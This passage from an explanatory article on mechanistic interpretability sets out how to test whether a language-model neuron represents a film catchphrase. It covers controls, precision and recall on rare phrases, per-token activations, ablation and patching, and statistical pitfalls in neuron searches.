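The controls determine which explanations a test can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If every text in the dataset is a person's name, a neuron for politics in general will pass. If the dataset contains politicians and random words, a neuron for people will pass. Comparing Buzz's line with random text would likewise let through neurons for film dialogue, so the test needs several kinds of text:

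| Texts | Examples | If the neuron fires | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase in varied settings and spellings | a script, a birthday card, "TO INFINITY AND BEYOND" | It may represent the phrase | If it misses only some spellings, it depends on particular tokens |
| Near misses | "x tends to infinity", "above and beyond", "to infinity and back" | It responds to a word or part of the phrase | It needs more of the phrase |
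| Buzz without the phrase | his other lines, descriptions of him | It may represent Buzz | Buzz alone isn't enough |
| The phrase from other speakers | a song, an unrelated character | It responds to the wording | It may need Buzz as the speaker |
| Paraphrases and translations | "for infinity and beyond", "Hasta el infinito y más allá" | It may represent the idea or the character's line | It may need the exact English words |

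The table is for a recognising neuron, measured at the last word of each example. Researchers would measure a completing neuron one token earlier and a holding neuron throughout the line.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned feature that shows why near misses matter. The feature responds to the expression "under one's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label did well on existing text because the passages that activated the feature contained the word. However, new sentences that a language model wrote to fit the label didn't activate the feature strongly. A neuron for Buzz's line could get the label "infinity" in the same way.

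The way researchers cut passages from longer texts can also give the answer away. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a public test in which language models judge whether marked tokens fit the explanation of a learned feature. In most passages that activated the feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the test's code, but the rule still scored 0.880 under a less favourable assumption about them.

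A neuron that responds to position could also look like a phrase neuron if " beyond" were always the twentieth token in a passage. To vary the position, Chen recommends cutting natural text at random points. The catchphrase shouldn't come at the start of a passage either, because models process the first token differently from later ones. When Chen left out the usual start-of-text marker, GPT-2 Small's internal state at the first real token was typically about 29 times as large as at other tokens. A neuron that appears to respond to "To" in that position could instead be responding to the start of the text.

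### The rarity problem

A neuron can pass all these comparisons and still spend most of its time responding to something else. Two measures help here:

precision = correct firings / all firings

recall = correct firings / all occurrences of the phrase

Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of its target and has one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, or 100 in 10 million tokens. If the target is a token that occurs 12,000 times in those 10 million, as " an" did in Miller and Neo's sample, the precision is 12,000/12,100, or about 99%. If the target is a phrase that occurs 10 times, the precision is 10/110, or about 9%. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, the phrase is absent 10 out of every 11 times the neuron fires.

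A balanced dataset would hide this, as it did for the compound-word neurons in Pythia. The test should therefore measure recall on a large collection of catchphrases and false alarms on ordinary text, then combine them:

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

Here r is the recall, q is the fraction of tokens in ordinary text that complete the phrase, and f is the false-alarm rate on all other tokens.

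Measuring recall and precision takes a lot of text. A neuron that fires on all 10 occurrences of a phrase could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. For a phrase that occurs once per million tokens, 90% precision allows only about one false alarm per 9 million tokens. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would need to see no false alarms in about 27 million tokens.

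The type of false alarm matters too. Gurnee and colleagues explain that low precision with high recall can mean that a neuron is polysemantic or that it represents something more general than the target, while high precision with low recall suggests something more specific. They found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so the neuron apparently represents titles in a broader sense. If our neuron's 100 false alarms were all heroic farewells, it would probably represent something broader than Buzz's line, whereas unrelated triggers would suggest polysemanticity.

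Some common scores barely fall in response to false alarms when the target is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring methods by taking the correct labels for a concept and either removing half of them at random or adding an equal number of wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Correlation failed when they used OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random examples from its GPT-2 XL work.

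AUC, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used for two-word phrases, was one of the measures that failed. A neuron that fires on every occurrence of the catchphrase and on one in 100,000 other tokens has an AUC of 0.999995, even if its precision is 9%. This helps explain how neurons in Gemma 3 4B could have an average AUC of 0.988 when almost none of them had the right phrase as their strongest trigger.

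### Checking each token

Researchers often reduce a neuron's response to a phrase to one number. Huang and colleagues took the maximum activation over a multi-token string, and Avrahamy and colleagues recorded the maximum over a whole example. This is reasonable for finding out whether a neuron responds to something in the text, but it hides what the neuron responds to. Consider three invented neurons:

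| Neuron | "To" | " infinity" | " and" | " beyond" | "!" | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word neuron for " infinity" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Recognising neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Holding neuron | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The activations at each token distinguish all three neurons. The mean activation can't tell any of them apart, and the maximum can't separate the word neuron from the recognising neuron. Near misses provide a further check, because the word neuron will also fire on " infinity" in "x tends to infinity".

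The test should record the neuron's activation at every token, from a few tokens before the opening quotation mark until after the line ends. When capital letters or missing spaces change how the line is split into tokens, researchers can compare activations at the last token of each word.

### Intervening on the neuron

Activations can show that a neuron carries information about the phrase, but not that the model uses that information. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information in a neuron by swapping activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year to the answer, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

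On most tasks, swapping groups of neurons whose explanations were relevant worked about as well as swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, but it still took hundreds of neurons to have much effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Backup neurons could explain some of these failures, so the results don't prove that the individual neurons did nothing.

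For Buzz's line, researchers should intervene at each position separately, then at all of them together. For a neuron that might complete the line at " and", the tests would be:

| Test | Intervention | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Give the neuron its average activation on near misses | " beyond" becomes less likely |
| Ablation with substitutes | Also remove other neurons that promote " beyond" here | Removing the neuron does further damage |
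| Patching | Swap its activations between "To infinity and" and "To Paris and" | " beyond" becomes less likely in the first and more likely in the second |
| Forced activation | Give it its usual catchphrase activation in other text | " beyond" becomes more likely |
| Unrelated text | Ablate it in news, mathematics and other film lines | Predictions hardly change |

Ablation should be repeated with the neuron's likely substitutes removed, because other neurons may back it up, as in Llama's vowel community. Suppose removing the neuron alone lowers the probability of " beyond" from 95% to 94%, removing only its five likely substitutes lowers it to 80%, and removing all six neurons lowers it to 30%. The first result suggests that the neuron hardly matters, but removing it once the substitutes are gone lowers the probability by 50 percentage points.

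Removing any sixth neuron might do the same extra damage, so researchers should repeat the experiment many times with a random neuron in place of the original. Most neurons are barely active at any given token, so removing one chosen completely at random would probably have little effect. The random neurons should therefore come from the same layer and have similar activations and similarly large output vectors. If removing the five substitutes and one of these neurons usually leaves " beyond" at about 78%, the original neuron's effect is unusual.

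Forced activation can miss a phrase neuron if the test multiplies the neuron's existing activation, which is usually close to zero on random text, so multiplying it has little effect. Puri and colleagues changed the activations of neurons and learned features while Gemma 2 2B continued random text, and measured how much more often the described concept appeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, neurons averaged about 0.01 and learned features about 0.16. But they multiplied each neuron's existing activation, while they set each learned feature to multiples of its highest observed activation. For a catchphrase, it would be better to set the neuron directly to the level it reaches on the phrase.

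The expected effect also depends on what the neuron does. Forcing a holding neuron on at the quotation mark should make the whole line more likely, starting with "To". Forcing a recognising neuron on wouldn't necessarily do this, since it fires when the phrase has already appeared. A better test for a recognising neuron is to follow the quotation with "This is the catchphrase of" and check whether ablating the neuron at " beyond" makes " Buzz" less likely. Researchers could repeat this with other catchphrases to rule out a neuron that merely helps the model name characters.

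### Searching hundreds of thousands of neurons

Some neurons can seem to match the phrase by luck. Suppose researchers write 20 pairs of passages, each with one catchphrase and one near miss, and look for neurons that are more active on the catchphrase in every pair. A neuron whose activations were unrelated to the difference would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing, or about one in a million. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so there would be a substantial chance that at least one passed by luck. Searching five positions would raise the expected number of lucky passes to about two. With 30 pairs and the same five positions, the expected number falls to about 0.002.

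These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they won't be if half the passages come from the same film script. They also rule out only luck as an explanation for passing the test. A neuron that responds to the token " infinity" would reliably pass if the near misses didn't contain that token.

After the search, researchers should keep the neuron, position and threshold fixed and test them on new text. That text should come from different sources, because many websites repeat the same film quotations. Accidental overlap between the search and test texts is easy to miss. Chen found that in delphi, a public evaluation program, the model that wrote each explanation had already seen 10 of the 50 examples used to test that explanation.

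It would also help to repeat the test with the wrong description. Chen found that, on passages cut at random points, one model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right explanations, but at only 0.013 when it used explanations of other features. For Buzz, researchers could test how well the chosen neuron detects ten other film catchphrases. If it detects those equally well, it probably responds to famous quotations in general.

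### Possible verdicts

The results could support several conclusions:

| Verdict | Activations on fresh text | Effects of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase neuron | Active at the expected positions in the phrase and rarely elsewhere | Changing it affects the predicted job, with little effect on other text |
| Member of a group | Active on the phrase and on other things, but the group as a whole is specific to the phrase | Its effect may be clear only when its substitutes are gone, and the group as a whole is important |
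| Word neuron | Active for one word of the phrase, including in near misses | It affects that word in many phrases |
| Speaker neuron | Active for most of Buzz's lines | It affects his other lines as well |
| No localised unit | No neuron or small group is reliably specific to the phrase | No small group has a large, specific effect |

Each of these conclusions applies to only one function, such as recognising the phrase or completing it. One neuron could recognise the phrase while a different group of neurons completes it. A neuron with 9% precision might also pass every intervention test. We could then say that it helps with Buzz's line, but not that it is the neuron for the line, because most of its activity occurs on other text.

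The last verdict is the hardest to justify, since a test can fail to find a neuron that exists. Researchers could check for this by running the same test on a known case. The " an" neuron would be a start, but it is much easier to find than a phrase neuron. A better check would be to teach a copy of the model a new catchphrase while changing the weights of only a few chosen neurons, much as Chang and colleagues did with memorised sentences. If the test couldn't find those neurons, its failure to find one for Buzz's line would be very weak evidence that none exists.
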